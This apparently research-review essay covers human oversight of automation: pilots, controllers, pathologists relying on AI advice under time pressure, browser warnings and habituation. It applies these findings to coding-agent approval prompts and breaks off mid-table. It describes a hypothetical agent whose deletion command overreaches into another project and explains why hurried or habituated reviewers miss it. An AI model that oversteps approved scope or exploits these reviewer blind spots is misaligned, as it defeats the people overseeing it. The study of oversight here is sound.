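Olson attributes the difficulty of detecting implementation conflicts to how pilots monitor automation. Pilots regularly scanned all the instruments in older cockpits, but in highly automated ones they tend to predict what the system will do and then check the few indications that would confirm it. For example, a pilot who has entered a new runway checks that it appears, and it does. The pilot doesn't expect the altitude limits to disappear, and so has no reason to check that they are still there.

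This also explains why "more than expected" was worse than other implementation errors. A pilot checking for the expected actions will find something missing if the automation does less than expected, but the check will pass if the automation does everything expected plus something extra.

An agent's overreach can go unnoticed in the same way. A developer who approves a command to delete .tmp files may check afterwards that those files are gone. The check succeeds even if the command also deleted files in a neighbouring project. A prompt that doesn't show a command's effects encourages this kind of check.

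Showing pilots the information isn't always enough. To detect one error, pilots needed to open a particular page of the flight computer, and nearly 25% of those who did still missed it. Olson blames the page's layout, which was crowded with similar-looking numbers. He recommends that displays use colour or sound to draw attention to important changes, and that they show a descent path as a picture when the pilot would otherwise have to combine several numbers.

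Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current type of aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automation behaved inappropriately, less likely even than pilots with fewer hours. Olson suggests they had forgotten part of their initial training but hadn't yet seen enough of the system's behaviour to replace it. The experiment had only 30 pilots, so each experience group must have been small, and the result is better treated as a hypothesis.

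His dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), also reports that pilots with high trust in air traffic control did worse, presumably because they saw less need to question a clearance. Pilots with low trust in automation did worse too, which is more surprising, since one would expect distrust to make people check more. Perhaps pilots who distrust automation use it less and so know less about how it behaves. Whatever the reason, telling reviewers to be more suspicious of a machine may not be enough to improve their judgment.

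### Loading a clearance with one button

The 1999 conference paper also included data link gating as a factor. Gating transfers a clearance from the message into the aircraft's automated systems, so the pilot doesn't have to type it in. In NASA test flights, pilots could choose to do this by pushing a single button, which saved them considerable work. Without gating, a pilot has to read each altitude and waypoint (a named point on the route) closely enough to enter it.

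According to Olson, automatic loading made pilots less aware of what their aircraft was doing. Those who had it were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were also slower to respond or did the wrong thing. Some tried to diagnose a fault in the autopilot, although it was doing what they had authorized. Manual entry may have helped by giving pilots an extra chance to compare the new altitude with the current one.

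An earlier MIT experiment, Hahn and Hansman's *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (1992), found the opposite. Airline pilots flew simulated descents and received a mix of acceptable clearances and faulty ones, which sent the aircraft into bad weather, gave an illogical route or gave the wrong destination. Pilots detected more of these errors when the flight computer was programmed for them than when they programmed it by hand. They detected the most when the clearance appeared as a picture. Hahn and Hansman suggest that automatic programming freed pilots to think about where the clearance would take them.

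The experiment followed one by Chandra, in which results from six pilots suggested that automation might make detection worse. But each level of automation in Chandra's study had its own type of display and procedure, so it was impossible to isolate the cause.

The most likely reason Olson's result differs from Hahn and Hansman's is that the two experiments used different kinds of error. Pilots have to look at the whole route to notice that it leads into a storm, and they have more attention for that when they aren't busy typing. But they may lose track of their current altitude when they don't enter the numbers, and they need to know it to notice that a "descent" is really a climb. Olson similarly says, in his review of other research, that automation can improve awareness of the general route while reducing awareness of the details. Making a reviewer retype part of an agent's command might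 therefore help them catch a wrong folder name but distract them from whether to delete anything at all.

### Pilots wanted consent, but less so when busy

Olson and Sarter also surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences* (2000). The pilots strongly preferred management by consent over both management by exception and full automation, and the reason they gave most often was control. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point.

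But the pilots leaned more toward management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task wasn't critical. Letting the automation handle unimportant tasks makes sense, and resembles an allow rule for low-risk commands. The choice is harder under high time pressure. Hurried pilots in the experiment gave poor consent, so asking for it provided less protection than usual, but management by exception would have required them to notice the same conflicts without being prompted. Switching would reduce their workload, but probably wouldn't help them catch more errors.

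Rejecting an action can also create work, as it does in Claude Code. In another study by Olson and Sarter, more than 75% of the problems that pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. The extra work is especially difficult for a pilot who is already behind, though this finding doesn't prove that it leads pilots to approve.

### When stepping in comes too late

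The usual argument for management by exception is that people should save their attention for the few cases that need it. Dekker and Woods tested whether air traffic controllers could do this. They brought together four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot, taught them the proposed rules for freer flight paths, and gave them incidents to resolve on a drawing of a radar screen.

In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after announcing a climb, so nobody knew how high it was. Two streams of traffic were about to cross. The participants disagreed about whether the aircraft would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base.

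One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft. Another replied that this would be "a mad scramble". They considered requiring every aircraft to announce its manoeuvres, but one controller said he would be too busy to listen. Taking control of only the leading aircraft could make matters worse, because those behind would still choose their own paths. A general warning wouldn't help much either, since the controllers couldn't tell pilots where the silent aircraft was going. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

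Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early doesn't yet know which aircraft are in danger, so has to restrict many of them. A controller who waits will know more, but may have time to redirect only a few aircraft and will have to give them detailed instructions. Early intervention also makes it hard to learn from experience. If nothing bad happens, the controllers can't tell whether they prevented a collision or delayed flights for no reason, so they may gradually wait longer, until a close call scares them into acting early again.

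This was an exploratory exercise with six people and no hard time limit. Nobody stepped in too late, so the exercise can't show how often people would do so or whether management by consent would do better. But the participants couldn't agree on what to do even with time to talk, and they would have had less time in a real emergency.

Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm that alerts a person only when some measure crosses a limit doesn't resolve the dilemma, because designers typically set limits that trigger the alarm too early or too late. They recommend that the automation continuously report how much difficulty it is having, so that the person can investigate before taking over. A coding agent could similarly report that two attempts at a repair have failed and that the next would require changing files outside the project, so that the developer knows this before having to decide whether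 to allow it.

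## Pathologists judging AI advice against the clock

An experiment with pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, measured the effect of a time limit, whereas Olson and Sarter's published findings don't show how much worse the hurried pilots did. The experiment also recorded the pathologists' opinions before they saw a machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the experiment.

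### Ten seconds per image

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25% tumour cells. If the pathologist estimates 30% and the true figure is 15%, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye. This is hard because they must judge the number of cells, not the area they cover, and some types of cell are much larger than others.

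The 28 volunteers were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician who worked with pathology samples. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate beside them. The AI was a working cell detector that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that they first calculated that entering an estimate would take about seven seconds. Pilot testers found that too short, so the researchers used the fastest tester's average time per image instead. After about seven and a half seconds, three-quarters of the time allowed, the page blurred the image and the AI's advice. If a participant hadn't submitted an estimate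 when the countdown ended, the page kept waiting for one.

### Measuring reliance on the advice

A common way to score reliance is to divide a person's shift toward the advice by the distance to it:

reliance = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist estimates 30% alone, the AI suggests 50%, and the pathologist then settles on 40%. The shift is 10 points out of a possible 20, so the score is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. But a final estimate of 20% would score −0.5, and one of 60% would score 1.5. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

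reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

A final estimate of 40% still scores 0.5, but one of 20% now scores 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25, even though the pathologist moved away from the advice. A pathologist who never looked at the AI's number but judged the image slightly differently two weeks later would also score above zero. The experiment didn't include a second round without AI, which would have shown how much of the score comes from such inconsistency.

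Mean reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by experience, from under five years to over 15. Each step up in experience was associated with a reliance score about 0.06 lower, a difference about as large as the increase under the time limit.

The time limit may not have caused the whole increase. For each participant, the same images were under the time limit in both rounds, so the first estimates of those images were hurried too, and they were further from the truth on average. It makes sense to move further from a worse estimate, and people might do so just by looking at the image again.

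Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. With the time limit, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the pathologist's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This analysis accounts for the direction of each shift, but the hurried first estimates could still explain the change. An experiment that limited time only in the second round would make the cause clearer.

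### Correct judgments abandoned

More reliance on the AI did not clearly make the pathologists less accurate. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues' *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), gives these average errors in percentage points:

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
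| With AI advice | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Time pressure had no significant effect on accuracy across both rows together (p = 0.19). Among the unaided estimates alone, the extra error under the time limit was just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.045). The test of both rows may have been weak, because its reported degrees of freedom suggest that it treated each person's four averages as if they came from four different people. The AI's advice clearly reduced errors, and it may have made up for some of the harm from hurrying.

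A small average error can still matter if it puts a sample on the wrong side of the 25% line. The researchers counted how often a pathologist's estimate was on the correct side before seeing the AI's advice, then moved to the wrong side after the AI gave an estimate there. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the time limit. The 280 estimates include cases where the AI was right, so the rate among cases where it could have misled someone must be higher.

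Pathologists also switched from the wrong side to the correct one, in agreement with the AI, 29 times, compared with the 38 harmful switches. By this measure, following contrary advice did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell. Some of these pathologists might have switched without any advice.

Hurrying may have affected how often these reversals happened, even though the counts were equal. A rate of 19 in 280 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 10%, so the study could have missed a moderate change. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurrying made the reversals more serious, because the average error among them was 27.8 points with the time limit and 19.4 without it. But each group had only 19 cases, and their errors varied widely. The difference is about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

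In a separate regression, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's own, and 0.30 when it was further away. This may mean pathologists could partly tell good advice from bad. The researchers didn't split this analysis by time limit, so it can't show whether hurrying weakened that ability.

All three papers analyse the same 28 people, so their agreement is not a replication. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with new pathologists. Newer experiments use very different tasks. For example, van Rossum (2025) asked 74 people to judge patterns resembling QR codes for a master's thesis. The pathology researchers point out that real pathologists feel hurried by the number of samples waiting for them, not by a countdown on each one.

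### Working faster, ignoring information, changing the rule

The usual theory is that people respond to time pressure in stages. They first work faster, and if that isn't enough, they filter out what seems less important, which is how Olson explained what the hurried pilots missed. Under still greater pressure, they switch to a simpler decision rule. Much of this theory comes from Payne, Bettman and Johnson's *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986).

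A thorough way to choose a flat is to score every option on features such as rent, size and location, weight each score by its importance, and add up the results. A simpler rule is to take the flat that is best on the most important feature. In computer simulations, Payne, Bettman and Johnson found that several simple rules were clearly more accurate than the thorough method when time was limited. Someone who runs out of time halfway through the thorough method may have scored two flats fully and the rest not at all. No simple rule worked well in every situation, but people in their experiments adapted well to time pressure.

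A hurried pathologist could scan the cells faster, look only at the densest part of the image, or start from the AI's number and change it only if it looks obviously wrong. The last option takes little time and works well if the advice is good. If the pathologists did this, it would explain why the time limit could increase their reliance on the AI without making them much less accurate. A developer who approves a command because the agent is usually right is using a similar rule.

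*When time is money* reports two experiments in which the time pressure came from the cost of delay rather than a deadline, as it does for a developer with an idle agent. People generally adapted well, but not when different features of the problem called for different strategies. In those cases, people told to emphasise accuracy earned less than people told to save effort, presumably because their extra care took more time than it was worth. The experiments didn't involve AI or approval, so they are only indirect evidence about blocking prompts.

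### Separating time from money

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested a larger group on puzzles in which participants chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 316 people to work with or without a timer. The timer showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle but didn't force an answer.

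Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle. Others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Participants earned one point for choosing the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

| | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Poor advice followed, no timer | Poor advice followed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
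| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

"Poor advice" here includes both second-best and wrong medicines. When people saw the advice first, the timer made them follow much more poor advice (p = 0.008), but their score barely fell. Only 40% of puzzles came with poor advice, and half of that advice still earned half a point. People may also have followed more good advice. As with the pathologists, the average result is a poor measure of how often people accepted the AI's mistakes.

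Under the timer, people who answered before seeing the advice followed poor advice less often than those who saw it first, but they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. An approval prompt is more like showing the advice first, because a developer usually sees the proposed command before thinking about what the agent should do.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues alternated timed and untimed periods for the same 159 people. When poor advice was shown first, reliance on it rose only from 51% without the timer to 56% with it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, so the untimed periods weren't a fair comparison. This may also have happened to the pathologists, half of whom started each round with the timer. If so, their experiment underestimates the effect of hurrying. The lasting effect of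 the timer also suggests that removing a deadline from an approval prompt might not immediately make users more careful.

Deadlines at work often come with a risk of loss, so it helps to test time pressure and potential losses separately. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After seeing an AI's answer, participants could confirm or change their own. In the baseline condition, each correct answer earned 50 cents. In another, wrong answers also cost 80 cents. In the timed condition, people had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn the 50 cents.

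The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer but hardly changed their accuracy. The time limit made them rush more than they needed to, taking about 20 seconds on average when they had 30, and their accuracy fell slightly. Reviews like these are so hard to judge that people do little better than chance, which may explain why extra care didn't help.

The time limit did the most harm when the AI's verdict came with an explanation written by ChatGPT. Hurried people were less likely to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. They probably became worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to greater reliance on the AI, but that alone should have made people accept more of the good advice too. The explanations may have made the advice harder to judge, because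 the researchers had ChatGPT justify every verdict, right or wrong.

### What extra time changes

People tend to stay close to a number or answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. If hurrying makes people anchor too closely on a machine's suggestion, giving them more time should help. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this by asking 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, much as a tester would seed an unsafe action. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds and couldn't move on early.

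People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions with either time limit. Treating that 10% as the false denial rate gives a d' of about 1.2 at 10 seconds and 1.7 at 25 seconds, but these values are approximate because some of the other predictions were also wrong. Extra time seems to have helped people recognise bad advice, not just made them more willing to disagree. The size of the improvement is very uncertain because there were only 47 people.

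A follow-up with 479 people was less encouraging. It gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. For cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong, Rastogi and colleagues report these accuracies:

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| No AI advice, always 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| Advice, always about 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| Advice, 25 seconds because the AI was unsure | 37.5% |
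| The same, and told that the AI was unsure | 43.8% |

Extra time made almost no difference unless people also knew that the AI's advice was uncertain. Even then, they did much worse than people who had never seen the advice. The experiment had no group that learned of the uncertainty without getting extra time, so the warning may account for most of the improvement. A developer might likewise benefit little from a longer deadline if the prompt gives no reason to doubt the command.

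### When following the machine means approving

None of these experiments asked people to allow or deny an action. The pathologists had to enter a number whether they agreed with the AI or not, whereas a developer can often approve a command with one keypress. The experiments support the narrower claim that hurrying can move people toward what a machine suggests, but Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research that found less reliance under time pressure as well as research that found more.

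One reason may be the stage at which time runs short. Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who answered before seeing the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, cutting the time for the first answer didn't consistently change reliance, but cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced it, because keeping the first answer took less work than weighing the advice. Time pressure may favour whichever answer is easiest to keep, and that is the AI's answer only if the person hasn't already formed their own.

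The effect on approvals should therefore depend on what the prompt implies. If it describes the .tmp deletion as routine cleanup, a hurried developer who follows that suggestion will approve. If a safety checker adds that the command also reaches a neighbouring project and recommends refusing, a developer who follows the advice will deny it. A deadline might then lead reviewers to catch more unsafe commands, but also to deny more safe ones when the checker is wrong. Testing this would require giving reviewers the same safe and unsafe commands with each kind of prompt, with and without a time limit.

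## Browser warnings and consent dialogs that interrupt a task

Computer users were allowing and denying requests for decades before AI agents appeared. They accept licences when installing software, respond to browser warnings about dangerous pages, and decide whether a phone app may use the microphone. Many of these dialogs block the person's work until they answer and have no deadline, much like a coding agent's approval prompt. Researchers have also tested some of these dialogs on far more people than they have agent prompts.

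### Clicking yes out of habit

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They tested 12 versions (a 2 × 2 × 3 design) that varied features such as how politely the dialog was worded and whether the button text pointed to a voluntary decision. An even split would put about 6,700 users in each version, enough to detect a difference of about two percentage points.

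In Böhme and Köpsell's experiment, fewer people agreed when the request was polite or when the buttons presented the choice as voluntary. Social psychologists had previously found that polite requests increase agreement. Böhme and Köpsell suspect that politeness did help slightly, but that a stronger opposite effect hid this. They argue that people have seen so many licence agreements that they blindly accept anything that looks like one.

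That habit makes sense for licences. Sauro points out in *Do Users Read License Agreements?* that anyone who clicks "Don't accept" can't use the software, so there is little reason to read the terms. In logs from about 2,500 software installations, he found that the median user spent six seconds on the licence page. He also quotes Böhme and Köpsell's finding that more than half of their users answered in under eight seconds, too little time to read the whole notice. A polite dialog with unfamiliar buttons looks less like a licence, so people may be more likely to stop and think.

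The drop in consent doesn't prove that everybody who accepted the other versions did so blindly. People who read a button that points to a voluntary decision learn that they can refuse without losing the software, so those who then decline have made an informed choice. A request for consent also has no wrong answer, so the experiment measured people's tendency to agree rather than their ability to tell good requests from bad ones. Still, the result suggests that people bring habits from other software to a new prompt, and a coding agent whose prompt resembles a licence page might get some of its approvals out of habit.

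### Warnings that most people obey

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked whether people click through every browser warning, which would make the warnings useless. They used data from people who had agreed to share usage data with Google or Mozilla. They counted 25,405,944 warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. Each warning filled the page and stayed there until the user left or clicked through to the site.

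Some warned of malware (harmful software) and others of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords. SSL warnings appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, which may mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection but often means that the site's owner has set something up wrongly. Users clicked through at these rates:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
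| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so their click-through rates are close to unsafe approval rates. This implies that users caught between 77% and 93% of the threats, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. All these prompts blocked the task until the user responded, so blocking alone can't explain why the testers' catch rate was so low.

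The browser warnings had several advantages over ordinary approval prompts. Like a safety checker that recommends refusal, they told people that the page was dangerous, and a button for leaving made the advice easy to follow. An ordinary prompt displays a command and leaves the person to find the danger. Most people also see browser warnings much less often than Claude Code users see permission prompts.

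The SSL rates are harder to interpret because false alarms are common. Earlier research that Akhawe and Felt cite found false SSL warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL. Clicking through a false warning is harmless, so Chrome's 70.2% clickthrough rate doesn't measure how often users approved something unsafe.

Differences in how the browsers handled warnings may explain part of the gap between Firefox's 33.0% and Chrome's 70.2%, so the gap doesn't show that Chrome's users were twice as careless. Chrome let no one past the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal, and the 70.2% excludes those warnings. If users would have left all those sites anyway, the exclusion accounts for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a person who leaves one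 suspicious site but visits another nine times. In Firefox, this person sees two warnings and clicks through one, or 50%. In Chrome, they see ten and click through nine, or 90%. A "don't ask again" button on an approval prompt can distort approval rates in the same way.

Chrome users got past SSL, malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users, and the number of clicks required doesn't seem to explain the difference. Chrome's SSL warning took one click and Firefox's took three, but Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks and Firefox's took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision and then click as many times as necessary. As further evidence, they report that 84% of Firefox users who made the first two clicks on the SSL warning also made the third. However, those users had already shown some determination, and the researchers couldn't measure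 how many gave up after the first click.

Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux doesn't stop anyone from typing a password into a fake bank page. For Chrome's malware warnings, however, Windows users clicked through more often than Linux users.

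The field data also suggest caution about Anthropic's test, which took place in an artificial setting. Laboratory studies of earlier but similar Firefox SSL warnings found click-through rates of 55% to 80%, compared with 33% in ordinary use. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a laboratory study of Internet Explorer, 53% of participants clicked through overall, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Bravo-Lillo's dissertation, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, also warns that people take more risks in experiments than in daily life. Changes in the warnings' wording may explain part of the difference for Firefox, but developers at their own desks may well catch more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

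### How quickly attention fades

Akhawe and Felt found signs of habituation to Chrome's SSL warnings. The most common error, a certificate from an unknown issuer, made up 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through 81.8% of those. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and people clicked through 57.4%. People clicked through about half of the unknown-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for about half of the expired-certificate warnings.

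But the common error may also have appeared more often on harmless sites that people visited repeatedly. Akhawe and Felt doubt this, because Firefox users confirmed all types of error at similar rates. Those rates cover only people who reached the last step of Firefox's warning, though, and anyone deterred by the error would probably have left earlier. To isolate habituation, researchers need to control how often each person sees a warning.

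In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), Anderson, Vance and colleagues showed 25 people the same warnings repeatedly while scanning them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in regions involved in attention fell as the warnings repeated, but it fell less when a warning kept changing its appearance. A second experiment, which used the mouse movements of 80 people on their own computers as a sign of attention, gave consistent results.

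Neither result shows whether attention returns after a night's sleep. To test this, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). Each day, participants saw 20 unchanging warnings four times each. They also saw another 20 warnings four times each, with a different change each time: a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

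On the first day, participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on each warning. The average fell to 8.1 on the second day and 7.4 on the fifth, so more than half of the week's decline came between the first two days. Within a day, each repetition reduced the average by about a quarter of a stop. Overnight, it recovered by 0.37 of a stop, roughly half of the decline over four viewings. By the fifth day, the brain scans showed no significant recovery.

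Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline within a day by about a third, but people still got used to them, and the overnight recovery didn't improve.

Rating the severity of warnings in a scanner differs from deciding whether to obey one, so Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment with students and their own Android phones. Every weekday, the students chose and installed three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Each app came with a list of permissions, and the students had to reject any app that asked to do one of four things: charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students first passed a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

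The researchers knew which requests were unsafe, so they could measure a true catch rate. It fell from 87% at the start to 55% at the end among students who always saw the same design, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing. The analysis covers 102 students and excludes 32 who took part for no more than the first seven days.

The students saw only about five warnings a day, or 71 over the three weeks. Anthropic's testers became much worse at catching dangerous commands after 50 prompts in a single session, but the field experiment shows that a slow pace doesn't prevent a decline. A break seemed to help a little. The odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a day or more away from the warnings, although this was significant only in a one-sided test.

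Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Students who rejected an app had to find another one, and those who installed a risky app would have discovered that nobody charged their credit card. They could have learned that the warnings didn't matter while still noticing them. But students who saw the changing design had the same experience, and their catch rate fell by 11 points instead of 32, so the warnings' appearance mattered a great deal. The changing design may also have made students more suspicious of all apps; the study doesn't report how often they rejected safe ones.

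People who are used to ordinary notifications can already be habituated to a security warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments on this effect, two in the field and one with brain imaging. It can happen even when people consciously know the difference between a notification and a warning. The effect was weaker when warnings looked distinct or required a different kind of response. Yet coding agents often use the same style of prompt for deleting .tmp files and deleting a production database.

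### In the middle of a task, or between two

Besides habituation, which concerns how many prompts a person has seen, blocking raises the question of what the person was doing when the prompt appeared. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied dual-task interference, the loss of performance when two tasks compete for attention. One of the two main theories is that the tasks share a limited supply of mental capacity, so each gets less. The second is that some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task has to wait or proceed without them.

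Jenkins and colleagues studied how a task harms people's responses to an interruption, whereas most earlier research was about how the interruption harms the task. They had 24 people learn which browser permissions were malicious and which acceptable, then judge permission requests in a brain scanner. In one condition, participants memorised a seven-digit code, answered a request while holding the code in mind, and then picked the code from a list. In another, they finished the code task first and then answered the request. In the third, they only answered requests. Participants had about seven seconds per request in every condition, so the comparison separates the effect of the interruption from that of the deadline.

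Participants gave the wrong answer to 22.9% of requests when these interrupted the memory task, 8.8% when they came after it, and 7.4% when there was no memory task. Waiting until the task ended removed nearly all the added errors, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

The brain scans suggest that interrupted participants made more mistakes because they had more trouble recalling facts, such as which permissions are malicious. When a request interrupted the memory task, activity was lower in the medial temporal lobe, a region people need for this kind of recall. Participants with a larger drop in activity also tended to have a larger increase in mistakes, though this correlation is imprecise with 24 people.

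Those percentages count all mistakes, which could include refusing acceptable permissions as well as allowing malicious ones. If half of the requests were malicious and the mistakes were evenly divided between the two kinds, the interruption cut d', the ability to tell the requests apart, substantially, from about 2.7 to 1.5. With the same share of malicious requests, d' could also have stayed at 2.7 while people became much readier to say yes, allowing about 45% of malicious requests and refusing almost no acceptable ones. A drop in d' fits the brain scans better, because people can't apply a rule they can't recall.

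Holding seven digits in mind is an unusual thing to do at a computer, so Jenkins and colleagues worked with Google engineers on a more natural test. They paid 856 people to watch a short video, describe it on another website and copy a confirmation code. At one of nine moments, a message appeared that looked like Chrome's offer to remove unwanted software. The researchers counted how many people ignored it:

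| When the message appeared | Ignored it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| Waiting for the site to process the video | 24.5% |
| After the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| When moving to the second website | 46.3% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74.5% |
| While typing | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| While copying the code | 87.2% |

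Overall, people ignored 80% of messages that arrived in the middle of an activity and 36% of those that arrived at a pause. Those who responded at a pause moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers take as a sign of reading.

In the second experiment, people could ignore the message and carry on with their task while it stayed on the screen. Ignoring it isn't the same as approving it, and an agent's blocking prompt would still need an answer. Jenkins and colleagues also counted clicking "Dismiss" as a response, because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message after reasonably suspecting it was malware. The experiment therefore measured whether people noticed and dealt with the message. Only the memory experiment, which used an artificial task, measured whether they chose correctly.

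Both experiments nevertheless show that halting a machine is different from interrupting a person. The fewest people ignored the message when it appeared while they were waiting for a page to load, and a developer watching the terminal while an agent works is in much the same position. An approval prompt at that moment blocks the agent but barely interrupts the developer. If the developer is writing an email instead, the same prompt interrupts the writing. Making the prompt non-blocking won't help if it still pops up over the email and the developer answers at once. To get the benefit that Jenkins and colleagues found, the request has to wait for a break in the developer's own work.

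*Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025) describes research led by Xuecong Lu at the University at Albany, which found that people are more vulnerable to phishing emails when they are juggling other tasks. DeGroote School of Business' *Information Systems Research Societal Impact* reports that small cues, such as a warning icon or a change of colour, work best when they appear just as a busy person turns to a suspicious message. Emails don't block anything, so these findings support the divided-attention part of the explanation but not any claim about halting the agent.

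### Making people look, and making them wait

If a prompt can't wait for a better moment, its designer can try to force people to pay attention. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed that this is hard. In their 2013 experiment, summarised by Vance and colleagues, participants answered a rapid series of identical dialogs before the message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. A year later, the same group found that showing a dialog more often cut the share who noticed immediately by about two-thirds.

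Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested "attractors", which draw attention to the text that matters for the decision. Some only made the text stand out, while others temporarily blocked the risky option, for example until the person moved the mouse across the text or typed it out. After a run of repetitive dialogs, people who saw one of the blocking attractors were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw an ordinary dialog.

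Disabling a button for the first few seconds sets a minimum decision time, whereas a deadline sets a maximum. The delay doesn't ensure attention, because a person can look away during a five-second wait. Typing out the name of a folder, by contrast, requires the person to look at it. The success of attractors that demand an action is therefore only weak evidence that a delay alone would work.

Akhawe and Felt's timings are only weak evidence for making users wait at a warning. Of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. The people who hesitated may already have been more worried, and delaying the others wouldn't necessarily have worried them too. Rastogi and colleagues' two experiments are better evidence because they enforced a wait. The larger one found almost no benefit from extra time alone,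 so a compulsory pause probably needs to come with something on the screen worth reading.

The waits also add up. Five seconds on each of 200 prompts is nearly 17 minutes, and many Claude Code users had already switched off prompts that took only a single keypress. A pause seems more sensible for a few dangerous commands than for every file edit. Even then, it would have to be short, because a developer who switches to another window during the wait will return to the prompt in the middle of another task.

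## Coding agents whose questions expire

Browser warnings stay on the screen until the user responds. Some coding agents put a time limit on their questions instead, so that a long job doesn't sit idle while the user is away. The silence rule then decides what happens, and it differs between products and even between two questions in the same product:

| Product | What it asks for | Deadline | If nobody answers |
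|---|---|---|---|
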